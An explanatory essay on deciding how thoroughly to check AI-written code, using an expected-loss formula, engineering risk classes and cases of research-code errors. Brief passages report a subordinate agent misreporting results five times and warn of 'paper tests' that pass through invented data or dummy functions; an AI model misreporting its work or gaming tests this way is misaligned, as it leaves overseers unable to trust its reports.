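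### Probability, impact and detectability

In *I still care about the code* (2025), Birgitta Böckeler, an engineer at the software consultancy Thoughtworks, described working with generative AI as constant risk assessment. Böckeler considers how likely the AI is to get something wrong, how bad the result would be, and how likely anyone is to catch it.

Böckeler's essay *To vibe or not to vibe*, which Programmer DD summarises in *When Should You Trust AI-Generated Code?*, turns these factors into questions. An error is less likely if the programming language is common, the problem is small and the agent has access to all the information it needs. To judge the impact, a developer can ask, "Would I release this if I were on call tonight?" The chance of noticing an error depends on the tests and on how well the developer knows the program. The developer can skip the review if an error is unlikely,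 harmless and obvious, but code needs an intensive review and a fallback plan if an error is likely, serious and hard to spot.

Most work falls between these extremes. In one project, Böckeler's team used AI to write specifications of an old system that thousands of outside partners relied on. The team rated all three factors as medium. The model often failed to follow instructions, an error could reduce revenue and damage reputation, and the team had no tests to compare against. In response, the team ran the prompts several times, examined the compiled programs, and planned to bring in experts and build tests comparing the new system with the old one.

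Impact can be hard to judge from the code alone. A blog post by ezyang (2026) describes a program at Meta that is about as simple as a program can be: it turns logs into web pages and changes nothing else. But people across the company use it to diagnose failures, and one of them would probably report a fault within a day. Although going back to an older version is easy in principle, new versions install themselves and most users don't know how to run an old one.

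In InfoQ's *From MCP and Vibe Coding to Harness Engineering*, Böckeler says these judgments become quicker with practice, especially the one about probability. But people learn only from the errors they discover. If ten of a person's last hundred scripts were wrong and they noticed only four, they would estimate an error rate of 4% from experience, when the actual rate was 10%.

### Willison's rule and how it eroded

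Willison's rule allows unread code only where a bug would hurt nobody but the code's user. Willison calls using unread code in software for other people "grossly irresponsible" because it puts their information at risk.

Willison nevertheless leaves some production code unread, and defends this by comparing the agent to another team in a large company. If that team offered an image-resizing service, Willison would read the instructions, start using it, and look at the source code only if something went wrong.

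Willison sees a weakness in the comparison because Claude Code, unlike a team, can't build a reputation or be held accountable for its mistakes. Another difference is that a company's image service may have many users who find its bugs, while a script an agent has just written has none.

Tidy instructions and tests used to suggest that someone had taken care over a program, but an agent can now produce both in half an hour. Willison therefore puts more trust in a tool that somebody has used every day for two weeks. Daily use is good evidence that the photo tool's ordinary functions work, but weaker evidence for the survey script, because people could use a wrong average every day without noticing.

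Willison also worries about the "normalization of deviance", in which people gradually accept a risky shortcut because nothing has gone wrong yet. Each time unread code turns out to be right, it becomes easier to trust the agent at the wrong moment. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) cites data suggesting that this can happen to whole teams. Faros AI followed 22,000 developers and found that changes merged without any review rose by 31.3% as teams used more AI. Osmani says reviewers couldn't keep up, so skipping review became normal without anyone deciding on it. Faros sells products in this market, so it has an interest in the problem looking serious.

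Willison's rule also leaves out the size of the loss. A bug that harms only the person using the code can still delete their only copy of 15 years of photos.

### Comparing a check with the loss it prevents

A simple calculation puts Böckeler's three factors together with the cost of checking. It uses five quantities:

- p is the chance that the code contains an error that matters.
- D is the chance that the user would notice the error in time without the check.
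- L is the loss if nobody notices in time.
- s is the share of the otherwise unnoticed errors that the check finds.
- c is the cost of the check, including the user's time.

Without the check, the expected loss is p(1 − D)L. This is the average loss over many similar cases, not a prediction for one of them. The check prevents a share s of that loss, so it is worth making when:

p(1 − D)sL > c

Probability, impact and detectability multiply here, although Böckeler speaks loosely of adding them. If the possible loss is close to zero, the expected loss is too, however likely the error is.

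D covers only errors that the user notices before they do harm. The fault reports that ezyang expects within a day would come after people had started relying on bad output, so they would reduce L and leave D unchanged.

The figures in the following examples are illustrative, and they value the user's time at $40 an hour.

### The photo tool with and without a backup

Suppose the photo tool has a 10% chance of an error that loses photos, and the owner wouldn't notice in time. A fifteen-minute test on a copy costs $10 and finds 70% of such errors. With a backup, a loss costs $50 in time spent restoring files. Without a backup, the owner would lose photos they value at $5,000.

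With a backup: 0.1 × (1 − 0) × 0.7 × $50 = $3.50

Without a backup: 0.1 × (1 − 0) × 0.7 × $5,000 = $350

The check costs more than it saves if there is a backup, and saves 35 times its cost if there isn't. But the backup itself reduces the expected loss much more than the check does:

| Precaution | Expected loss that remains |
|---|---|
| None | $500 |
| Check only | $150 |
| Backup only | $5 |
| Both | $1.50 |

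A lost photo costs $50 only if the owner discovers the loss while the backup still contains the photo. Suppose one loss in twenty goes unnoticed until the backup has expired. The average cost is then 0.95 × $50 + 0.05 × $5,000 = $297.50, and the check prevents about $21 of expected loss, which is enough to justify spending fifteen minutes on it.

Checking a tool can be worthwhile even when using the tool isn't. Suppose sorting the photos by hand would take three hours, worth $120, and getting a tool from an agent takes fifteen minutes, worth $10. Without a backup, the owner saves $120 but spends $10 on the tool and $10 on the check, and still faces an expected loss of $150, so the owner ends up $50 worse off. With a backup and no check, the owner ends up $105 better off. Sorting by hand can also lose photos, so a full comparison would include that risk.

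### How many checks the survey script deserves

For the survey script, suppose there is a 15% chance of an error that matters and a 30% chance that the researcher would notice it anyway. A wrong published result would cost $20,000 in wasted work and corrections. Five hours of checking costs $200 and finds 60% of the errors that would otherwise go unnoticed.

0.15 × (1 − 0.3) × 0.6 × $20,000 = $1,260

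The check prevents more than six times its cost. To find out how much this depends on the guess about p, the researcher can calculate the value at which the check only just pays:

p = c / ((1 − D)sL) = $200 / (0.7 × 0.6 × $20,000) ≈ 2.4%

The check is therefore worthwhile at any error rate above about 2.4%, if the other figures are right. Measured error rates for comparable code are well above that.

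The calculation can also help the researcher decide when to stop. Suppose each further check also costs $200 and finds half of the errors that remain:

| Check | Expected loss before the check | Loss it prevents | Gain after its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $2,100 | $1,260 | $1,060 |
| Second | $840 | $420 | $220 |
| Third | $420 | $210 | $10 |
| Fourth | $210 | $105 | −$95 |

The researcher should stop after the third check, even though some risk remains. Assuming that each check finds half of the remaining errors is optimistic unless the checks are of different kinds, because an error that survives one check will often survive a similar one.

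The cost of a check should include time spent on false alarms. If an AI reviewer performed as well on the photo tool with a backup as it did in Shen and colleagues' experiment, it would catch 53% of the errors for about nine cents, preventing 0.1 × 0.53 × $50 = $2.65 of expected loss. It would also have a 6% chance of rejecting a correct tool, so spending fifteen minutes, or $10 of the owner's time, on each false alarm would add about 0.9 × 0.06 × $10 = $0.54 to the cost. The total is still below $2.65, so the automated review would be worth having even though the owner's own $10 test isn't.

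### When the figures are guesses

Nobody knows p accurately for a particular script. Testing reduces the uncertainty slowly, because a tool that passes 1,000 random trials could still fail on 0.3% of photos, or 30 in a library of 10,000.

A rough estimate of p is often enough to make the decision. The photo owner's $10 test is worth paying for only if p is above about 29% with a backup, or above about 0.3% without one. So an owner who guesses only that p is between 1% and 25% can still choose correctly, by skipping the test if there is a backup and running it if there isn't.

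The survey example is less clear if several guesses are wrong at once:

| Assumptions | p | D | s | L | Loss the check prevents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopeful | 5% | 60% | 40% | $5,000 | $40 |
| Original | 15% | 30% | 60% | $20,000 | $1,260 |
| Pessimistic | 25% | 10% | 80% | $50,000 | $9,000 |

The $200 check isn't worthwhile under the hopeful assumptions, so it makes sense to start with the cheapest checks, such as counting rows, which are worthwhile under all three sets of assumptions. Their results can then improve the guess about p.

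Averages for D and L can also hide a connection between them. Suppose half of a script's possible errors are obvious and would cost $100 if missed, while the other half are invisible and would cost $10,000. On average, D is 50% and L is $5,050, so the formula gives an expected loss of 0.5 × $5,050 = $2,525 per error. The true figure is $5,000, because the user catches only the cheap errors. Calculating the loss separately for each kind of error is safer. For the photo tool, this means separating misfiled photos from deleted ones.

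### Rare disasters and many small risks

An average loss can depend mostly on events that the user has never seen. Suppose 99 of every 100 errors cost $50 and the other one costs $50,000. The average is $549.50, and the $50,000 error accounts for 91% of it. After twenty errors, a user has an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) of having seen only the $50 kind, and would then probably estimate L at $50.

Even a correct estimate of the average loss can mislead a person who couldn't absorb the worst case. A certain loss of $500 and a 1% chance of losing $50,000 have the same expected value, but the second could ruin someone with $10,000 in savings. The user should therefore consider the worst case before the average. A spending cap or a backup the tool can't reach can put a known limit on an otherwise unlimited loss, which makes the average a more reasonable guide.

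Small risks also add up. If a person has 100 tools, each with an independent 1% chance of a serious failure, the chance of at least one failure is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

To keep the overall chance below 5%, each tool's risk would have to be about 0.05%, or one in 2,000. Hardly anyone could test a personal script well enough to show that its risk is that low.

The failures may not be independent, because one model could have written the same mistake into many of the tools. The average number of failures would still be one, but having none and having several together would both be more likely. This makes protection that covers all the tools at once especially valuable. A $60 backup drive that protects against failures in 100 tools costs only 60 cents per tool.

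### Losses to people who didn't agree to the risk

Suppose putting the photo tool online saves its owner $500 worth of time and has a 1% chance of exposing the relatives' private pictures, which would do $20,000 of harm. The expected harm is $200, so the benefits seem to exceed the costs, but all of the risk falls on the relatives, who get none of the benefit.

For losses like this, setting a limit makes more sense than calculating an average. The owner could decide to keep the tool offline until the pictures are safe from strangers, however much time it would save. Asking the relatives would also help, but only if they understand the risk. Willison's "hurts only you" is such a limit, because a large benefit to the user doesn't excuse harm to someone else.

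The limit can't be zero, since even an ordinary email can expose somebody's address. But with a limit in place, the owner can't use their own convenience to justify a serious risk to other people. Once the tool is within the limit, the owner can use the expected-loss calculation to help choose between the remaining options.

### The cost of checking too much

People who worry about bad code can easily overlook the cost of excessive checking. Four hours of checks on the photo tool would cost $160, more than the $120 saved by not sorting the photos by hand. Someone who felt obliged to do that much checking would be better off sorting the photos by hand. The time could also be more useful elsewhere, such as on the survey script.

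Osmani similarly argues that giving a two-person prototype a large company's review process adds work without any benefit, while releasing a payment system just because its tests pass risks serious incidents. For a solo project with no users, Osmani considers it defensible to let AI do almost all the reviewing, provided the tests are real. Review can be postponed while a project has no users, but the code still needs testing.

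mySociety's *How can we tell when AI is actually the right tool* (2026) compares the cost of producing an answer with the cost of verifying it. When both are low, as with drafting a letter, AI may save only a little time on each task, though the benefit can grow with use. One of its suggestions for other tasks is to break the verification problem into smaller parts. The survey researcher could do this by checking the row counts, the treatment of blanks and the final average separately, because each is much easier to verify than the whole table.

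### Multiplying ranks

Organisations can't ask everyone to estimate losses in dollars, so many use ranks or classes instead. In failure mode and effects analysis, a long-established engineering method, engineers list the ways a product could fail and rank each from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. Traditionally, they multiply the three ranks to get a risk priority number and deal with the highest-numbered failures first.

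Making the list is useful, because it forces the photo tool's owner to think about deletion and misfiling separately. The multiplication is harder to justify:

| Failure of the photo tool | Severity | Frequency | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It deletes the only archive | 10 | 1 | 6 | 60 |
| It puts some pictures in the wrong month | 2 | 6 | 5 | 60 |

The products are equal, although nobody would consider these failures equally important. Ranks only put things in order, so a severity of 10 isn't necessarily five times as bad as a severity of 2. In dollars, it could be thousands of times as bad. Multiplying probabilities by dollars avoids this problem, though the result is only as accurate as the estimates. In 2019, a joint handbook of the American and German car industries replaced the product with a table that gives priority to severity.

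alexandrelheinen, in *Where to do Vibe Coding*, avoids multiplication by using the higher of two ratings. One is criticality, the possible impact of a failure, and the other is novelty, how unfamiliar or complex the task is for the model. If either is high, the rule forbids vibe coding. A low rating for novelty therefore can't cancel out the danger of deleting an archive. But the rule also forbids a harmless experiment with an unusual algorithm, even if anyone could see at once whether it worked. It has no separate place for detectability.

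### Classes for software and analysis

NASA sorts its software into classes, which determine how many of its engineering requirements apply. An older edition of the scheme, described in NASA's *Classification and Safety-Criticality*, runs from class A, for systems that carry people into space, to class E, for exploring design ideas and minor desktop analysis. Classes F to H cover business and office software. NASA applies all the project requirements to class A and significantly fewer to class E. If software fits more than one class, it goes in the higher one.

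NASA's examples of class E include file converters and programs that look for correlations in data. The photo tool would probably fit there, or in class H with other desktop software. The survey script would fit class E while the researcher is only exploring the data. But class E excludes software that could damage the integrity of scientific results, so a script that produces a published table would probably belong in class D, which includes some secondary analysis of scientific data. A 2013 procedure at NASA's Langley Research Center, since expired, required a written record of the class and an independent assessment of it, even for class E.

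The German Aerospace Center (DLR) would treat the published table differently. *DLR Software Engineering Guidelines* (Schlauch, Meinel and Haupt, 2018) describes four classes of software, numbered 0 to 3. Class 0 covers small programs for personal use, such as simple administrative scripts and scripts that process data for a publication, so the photo tool and the survey script would both belong there. Each institute decides what class 0 requires, for example to maintain good scientific practice.

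A script shared outside the organisation needs at least class 1, which means others must be able to reproduce the current version and see its known problems. If a program's failure would be a serious risk to the institute, the guidelines recommend class 3 regardless of the program's size. This could apply to a script that many of the institute's results depend on.

The two schemes probably treat publication scripts differently because they have different purposes. The German classes are mainly meant to protect an institute's investment and knowledge, so they depend heavily on a program's size, its users and how long people will maintain it. A short script that one person uses once scores low on all of these, even if thousands of people read the result. The guidelines also suggest measuring size by effort, and count up to one person-year as small. Agents make this a poor measure because they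 can write a large program in a day.

The UK Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025) covers analysis produced with any software. It asks for assurance in proportion to the risk and complexity of the work. The factors include how new the method is, how precise the answer must be, and how much the decision depends on this one analysis. It says that simple analysis with a minor influence on a decision doesn't need months of assurance.

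Someone other than the analyst must formally check every analysis, however quick or simple. For the survey script, the researcher's own tests aren't enough, but a review by one suitable expert may be. If there isn't time to check everything, the analyst should deal with the greatest risks first and tell the person who requested the work what remains unchecked. High risks need further checks, or the analysis may have to stop.

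The AQuA Book also notes that analysts can rarely change how much harm an error would do, so they mostly have to make errors less likely. This is true of the survey script, because its author can't control how readers use a published result. The photo tool's owner, however, can reduce the harm by keeping a backup.

ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security specialists, offers a traffic-light table for vibe coding. Prototypes, internal tools and scripts outside live systems are rated green, with light human review, a record of the prompts and no real customer data. Business logic and connections to other services require caution, including human review and a separate test environment. Health, finance and login systems are rated red, which means restricting or prohibiting vibe coding.

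The table is quick to use, but it sorts programs mainly by type, which doesn't determine the possible loss. The photo tool is rated green whether or not there is a backup. The survey script looks green too, but ISACA warns that even simple programs carry more risk if they handle personal information. For personal tools, ISACA's list of questions is more useful than the colours. The questions include whether anyone would notice a fault in time and who is accountable for the output.

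| Method | Photo tool | Survey script |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | Make a backup; add the $10 test if a loss could outlast it | Up to three $200 checks, on the original figures |
| Failure mode and effects analysis | List each failure and start with deletion | List errors such as a missing year or miscounted blanks, and start with those that change the conclusion |
| NASA's classes | Probably class E or H, with few requirements | Class E for exploration, probably class D for a published table |
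| German Aerospace Center's classes | Class 0, so the institute decides | Class 0 for personal use, class 1 or higher if outsiders receive it |
| AQuA Book | Not covered, because it isn't analysis | A separate person must check it |
| ISACA's table | Green, with light review | Green by type, but riskier if it contains personal data |

### Repeating the assessment when the use changes

A class or calculation applies only to the use it was based on. NASA's *Transition to a Higher Class* requires project managers to update their plans when software moves to a higher or lower class. The German guidelines also call for regular reviews of the class. Personal tools have no project manager, so nobody is responsible for noticing when their use changes.

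Osmani calls the stage when a private project first gains users "the dangerous middle", because people often keep their old habits for several months too long. Osmani's assessment uses three factors that are easy to revisit: what happens when the code breaks, how long it will be in use, and how many people need to understand it. If the researcher's survey script becomes the standard script for a whole department, all three change at once. An error that would have cost $20,000 in one paper could cost $200,000 across ten, and $200 of checking would then pay for itself at an error rate of only about 0.24%.

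## How much checking does research code need?

Research code is a hard case because errors in reported results mostly harm readers and the right answer is often unknown. Hatton, in *Defects, Scientific Computation and the Scientific Method*, gives the example of seismic surveys, which use echoes to map rock deep underground. Nobody can see the rock directly, and even drilling a well disturbs it. Scientists often have only a rough idea of the right answer, so a result with a large error can still seem plausible.

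The researcher's hopes make this worse, because people look for bugs when a result disappoints them and start writing it up when it pleases them. Suppose ten of a hundred scripts contain an error, and half of the errors favour the researcher's theory and half count against it. The researcher searches thoroughly after each disappointing result and finds four of the five errors there, but looks only quickly at the welcome results and finds one. Four of the five remaining errors favour the theory, so the checking has halved the number of errors but introduced a bias.

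### Exploratory and reported results

Light checking is usually enough for an exploratory result, which only guides the researcher's next step. More checking is needed when an error could make a good idea look useless, because researchers rarely repeat an analysis they have given up on. Before dropping a promising idea, the researcher can run the script on invented data that contains the effect they are looking for. If the script doesn't detect the effect there, its failure to detect it in the real data is little reason to drop the idea.

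Researchers can share a result in a talk or an email long before they publish it. After they share it, their next experiment may not correct a mistake in time.

Reported results are also a selection. People run many analyses and report the striking ones, and errors can easily produce striking results. If each of 20 independent analyses has a 5% chance of an error that creates a false but exciting result, the chance of at least one is:

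1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

The script behind an exciting result is therefore more suspect than the others in the same folder, even if one agent wrote them all. It needs new checks, whatever it passed during exploration. The researcher should rerun it from the original files, since it may still contain a filter that someone added for a single plot. They should also write down choices such as how it treats blank values, recalculate the main result by another method, and ask a second person to review the script. The earlier calculation for the survey script suggests that several hours of checking are worthwhile even if errors are fairly rare.

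### The record of human-written code

Researchers made serious coding errors long before they had AI agents. More than half of researchers write their own code, and one in five of those has no formal training in coding, according to figures from the UK's Software Sustainability Institute cited in *Software broke scientific reproducibility. AI hallucinations made it worse* (Buntz, 2025).

Professional scientific software has had problems too. *The T-Experiments* (Hatton, 1997) describes a comparison of nine commercial packages for processing seismic data, developed separately by rival companies. The packages processed the same data with the same settings, which a 46-page document specified exactly, and the main sequence consisted of 14 published algorithms. After the first step, which only read and reformatted the data, the results agreed to within about 0.001%. By the end, they agreed to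 only one significant figure, although geologists needed two or three for some of their conclusions. Hatton warns that differences this large could lead a company to drill a $20 million well in the wrong place.

Faulty software caused the disagreement. When the researchers reported particular discrepancies to the developers, each investigation found a fault, and correcting it removed the discrepancy. No single package caused the problem, since different packages were furthest from the others at different stages. The differences also followed patterns in the data rather than looking random, which made them more likely to mislead. The results moved closer together as developers fixed faults, but Hatton points out that nobody could tell whether they were getting closer to the correct answer. According to Never Work in Theory's *How Reliable is Scientific Software?* (2021), an earlier paper on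 the experiment found that disagreement grew by about 1% for every 4,000 lines of code.

Soergel (2015), in *Rampant software errors may undermine scientific results*, tried to estimate how often such faults make a published result wrong. The estimate multiplies the number of lines by the share that run, the errors per line, the chance that an error changes the result, and the chance that the wrong result looks plausible. For a typical medium-sized analysis in biology:

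100,000 × 0.2 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 2 errors

For a short program that someone has tested with great care:

1,000 × 1 × 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 errors

Soergel concludes that the first result is almost certainly wrong and the second has a 5% chance of being wrong. The first conclusion is slightly too strong, because an average of two errors still leaves a 14% chance of none if errors occur independently. The inputs are also guesses, which Soergel calls "rank speculation", and changing any of them by a factor of ten changes the expected number of errors by the same factor.

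The last input matters most for coding agents. Soergel raises it from 10% to 50% for the well-tested program because testing removes the bugs that give absurd output. Agents do something similar when they fix crashes, so their remaining errors are more likely to look plausible.

### A spreadsheet error and a reversed sign

In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that economies shrank by an average of 0.1% a year when public debt exceeded 90% of national income. The finding influenced the debate over government spending cuts after the financial crisis. The US House of Representatives passed a budget plan that cited the finding as its only evidence on how high debt affects growth.

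Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013), in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?*, couldn't reproduce the result from the public data, so they asked for the original spreadsheet. Its formulas averaged rows 30 to 44 instead of 30 to 49, which left out five countries. This became the famous part of the story, but it accounts for little of the difference:

| Departures from the recalculation | Average growth with debt above 90% |
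|---|---|
| None | 2.2% |
| Spreadsheet error only | 1.9% |
| Excluded years only | 1.9% |
| Weighting by country only | 1.9% |
| Excluded years and weighting | 0.3% |
| All three | 0.0% |
| All three and a copying error | −0.1% |

Reinhart and Rogoff left out some early postwar years for three countries, and they gave each country equal weight however long its debt had been high. These choices distorted the result far more together than either did alone. The exclusions left New Zealand with a single high-debt year, in which its economy shrank by 7.6%, and the weighting made that year count as much as Britain's 19 high-debt years. Even without the spreadsheet errors, they would have reported growth close to zero.

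Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the spreadsheet error but defended the weighting, and no test of the code could settle whether that weighting was right. Herndon and colleagues prefer to weight every year equally, though they concede that 19 years in one country may not contain 19 times as much information as one year.

A coding error in the structural biologist Geoffrey Chang's group did much more damage. The group used X-rays to work out the shapes of proteins that move substances across cell membranes. A program written in the laboratory swapped the two measurements in each pair, which reversed the sign of their difference. The resulting map was a mirror image of the real one, and the group retracted five papers published between 2001 and 2005.

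In *Analysis of errors in the structure determination of MsbA*, Jeffrey (2009) tested how easily such an error could escape notice. He reversed the sign in data for two other proteins and ran standard software on it. The usual measures of quality were almost the same for the right and wrong versions, because they depended on the size of the differences and not on their sign. A sharp map would probably have revealed the error, since the spirals in a protein normally turn in one direction, but the group's maps were too blurred to show this clearly.

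Another warning was that the proposed structure fitted the measurements poorly, which the group put down to disorder in the crystal. For one protein, they then fitted 16 copies of the structure at once, which improved the score without correcting the structure. Jeffrey suspects they cared more about reaching a publishable score than about how well the structure matched the map. Other researchers' work eventually exposed the mistake. Chang later told Gawrylewski of *The Scientist* that he "didn't question" the program's output at the time.

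### Whether AI-written code must do better

If an agent made errors no more often than people do, and nothing else changed, that would be enough to justify using it instead of writing the same analysis by hand. Writing it by hand would take longer and be no more accurate.

But agents also let people run more analyses. A research group that reports ten analyses a year with a 10% error rate publishes one wrong result on average. If agents let the group report 40 with the same error rate, it publishes four. To keep the number at one, the error rate would have to fall to 2.5%.

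Writing code by hand also involves some incidental checking. A researcher who writes the line that handles blanks has to think about them, at least briefly, whereas someone who receives a finished table may never do so. If many research groups use the same model, they may also share its mistakes, which makes agreement between their papers weaker evidence.

The best reason for a higher standard is that checking now takes much less work. Soergel wanted scientists to trust a result only after they had obtained it with completely different software and methods. Few could do this before AI agents made it easy to write a second program.

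Big Muddy Blog (2026) describes how the economist Scott Cunningham asked Claude Code to run the same analysis with six packages in R, Python and Stata. The analysis tested whether closing psychiatric hospitals affected homicide by comparing changes in places where hospitals closed with changes elsewhere. The data and instructions were identical, but some versions gave very different results. The packages differed in how they handled problems with the weights that make the two groups of places comparable, and they didn't always report those problems.

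Someone who used only one package would probably have published its answer without knowing that another package gave a different one. So it seems reasonable to accept roughly human reliability for exploratory work and to require more when reporting a result. This also applies to code people write themselves, because they can use the same quick checks.

### Good engineering and bad research

A coding error makes a program do something the researcher didn't intend, whereas an error of judgement remains even if the program works as intended. The spreadsheet's missing rows were a coding error, but giving one year in New Zealand the same weight as 19 in Britain was a matter of judgement. Some cases fall in between, such as when a program counts a blank survey answer as zero because the researcher never considered how to treat blanks.

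Coding errors and bad decisions require different checks. A second programmer who follows the same instructions will often expose a coding error but will repeat any bad decision in those instructions.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that agents were much better at coding than at judgement. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when tables of data have changed so much that a model's predictions are no longer reliable. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to write a paper for a leading conference. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's version. The scores were 2 and 1 out of 6, both of which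 meant rejection.

The agents did all the engineering. They repaired computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and supplied code to reproduce every result. People stepped in to work around a fault in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. The engineering went better than most collaborators expected, as nine of the 11 had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

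The research went wrong when the agents abandoned their sensible initial ideas, which were similar to those of the original authors, after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few ways of detecting changed data, failed, and concluded that the model's internal signals were no use for this. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy, which even perfect code would not have fixed.

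AI reviewers pointed out many of the same weaknesses and never accepted a draft in the agents' own review process, but the agents responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The reviewers mixed fatal objections with minor ones, and the agents treated them as about equally important. A researcher who asks an AI reviewer about a survey analysis may get a similarly mixed list and will have to decide which items threaten the conclusion.

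The agents did not hide failures or invent support for exciting claims. Five times, a subordinate agent misreported a result, but the main agent had instructions to double-check such work and caught the mistake each time. In the second project, a new experiment seemed to contradict the paper's negative finding until the agent rechecked the statistics and found an error. Rechecking was good practice, but the agent did it because the result was surprising.

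Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Two of the researchers are also known for doubting that AI will soon automate its own development, as they acknowledge in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. But a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in different agent software had much the same problems, and the researchers published their logs and reviews. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, which may do better. For now, working code is weak evidence that an agent's research is sound.

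### Guidance for scientists

Official advice mostly puts the responsibility on researchers, who must answer for errors in their published results even if AI wrote the code. In *Ten Simple Rules for AI-Assisted Coding in Science*, Bridgeford, Campbell and colleagues (2025) tell scientists to learn about the problem before asking for code, specify the correct behaviour in tests before the agent writes the program, and read and understand the code. They also warn about "paper tests", which pass because the agent has used invented data or a dummy function.

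Their rules are for software that people will use more than once, and they explicitly exclude one-off scripts. A survey script that runs once to produce a published table therefore falls outside the stated scope, although their position on responsibility clearly covers the table. Readers depend on the table just as much even if the script runs only once, so the researcher should still follow the rules on testing and review. The advice on making software easy to maintain matters much less here.

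In *Responsible use of AI in research software*, a guide from the Software Sustainability Institute, Edmunds calls for scrutiny, disclosure and accountability. Edmunds advises people to review, edit and test AI-generated code before sharing it, and to consider keeping it for personal projects if they doubt its reliability. The guide supports its warning with the claim that AI code has 1.7 times as many defects. That figure comes from a weak comparison by CodeRabbit, but the advice doesn't depend on it.

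For journals, Edmunds cites guidelines from the Committee on Publication Ethics and the World Association of Medical Editors that require authors to disclose their use of AI and take responsibility for everything in the paper, including the parts a tool produced. These guidelines cover AI in scholarly publishing generally. When Edmunds wrote, there were no ethical guidelines specifically for research that relies on AI-written code. Individual journals may have further requirements.

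Edmunds also recommends telling the journal what human review the code received. This is more useful than a bare statement that the authors used AI, which doesn't help a reader judge the table. For the survey paper, the authors could write that an agent produced the script, that one of them read the lines that filter and recode answers, and that another recalculated the main averages in a spreadsheet.

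Sharing the code is better still, because readers can check it themselves. Herndon and colleagues found the missing rows only after they received the spreadsheet, and Jeffrey reports that the source code for the program that reversed the sign was unavailable.

### The dispute in AI safety research

People who study the safety of AI systems disagree about whether they need to understand the code behind their experiments. Some argue that they do, because repeating and refining an experiment removes only the errors that affect something the researcher is watching. Suppose a script measures how often a model gives deceptive answers to 200 questions. Some replies never arrive because the model takes too long, and the script counts these as honest. A new training method makes the model slower:

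| | Replies received | Deceptive replies | Rate the script prints | Rate among replies received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 120 | 20 | 10% | 16.7% |
| After training | 60 | 10 | 5% | 16.7% |

The method appears to halve deception but has only produced more missing replies. Rerunning the experiment gives about the same result because the mistake is in the script. The researchers would probably have looked for a bug if the deception rate had doubled, but they were hoping for a fall. In most fields, later work may eventually expose such an error. The correction could come too late if a company has already released a model partly because of this result.

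BlueDot Impact's *Why you should vibe-code your AI safety research sprint project* takes the opposite view for beginners with 30 hours to complete a project. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, advises them to let AI write all the code, because the skill they most need is choosing experiments and learning from the results, and they will get more practice at it if they don't spend the time programming. To check that the code does what they intended, BlueDot suggests they have the model summarise it and keep asking questions until they feel confident.

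This is good advice for most exploratory work. Someone who spends 20 of the 30 hours on programming has little time left to discover which questions are worth asking. But the suggested check is weak, because if the model misinterpreted the experiment, its explanation of the code may contain the same mistake. In O'Brien and colleagues' survey, scientists' confidence in evaluating AI output was almost unrelated to the number of checks they reported. A bug can also leave beginners with a false idea of how AI models behave. Counting how many replies the script scored takes a minute and would expose the mistake in the deception example.

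BlueDot Impact also encourages participants to share their projects, partly because sharing can lead to their next opportunity. Once they share a project, its result is no longer exploratory. Most readers will treat a student project cautiously, so a clear note about what the student did and didn't check may be enough. A result that helps a company decide whether to release a model would need more than a note.

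Understanding the code matters most for results of that second kind, but reading it is not enough. The co-authors and reviewers of the medical survey missed a simple recoding mistake. People can also find important errors without reading any code, as happened with the count of replies. For a result that may influence a release, researchers need to understand how the code selects, scores and excludes data, and they need an independent check of the main figure. For a weekend experiment that only suggests what to try next, reading every line would usually take more time than it saves.

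### Which mistakes matter

Choosing among packages like Cunningham's six is one of many small choices in research, and nobody can examine every choice equally closely. A useful test is to change a doubtful choice and see whether the conclusion changes. In the exercise survey, counting blanks as zeros instead of leaving them out reverses the comparison between office workers and people at home, so the researcher has to check the questionnaire's wording. If office workers had come out ahead either way, a sentence reporting both figures would have been enough.

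The test works only for choices that someone has noticed. Chang's group wouldn't have thought to reverse a sign they believed was right. Agents can help by listing the choices they made, and comparing packages can reveal some that the list omits.

Some mistakes are also worth making for what they teach. A student who traces a strange average back to a bad join will probably check row counts for years afterwards. If an agent repairs every such error without mentioning it, the student's results improve but the student may learn nothing about joins. This is a reason to let beginners find some errors themselves in exploratory work, where a mistake wastes only an afternoon. Asking the agent to point out suspicious numbers without fixing them would give beginners that practice.
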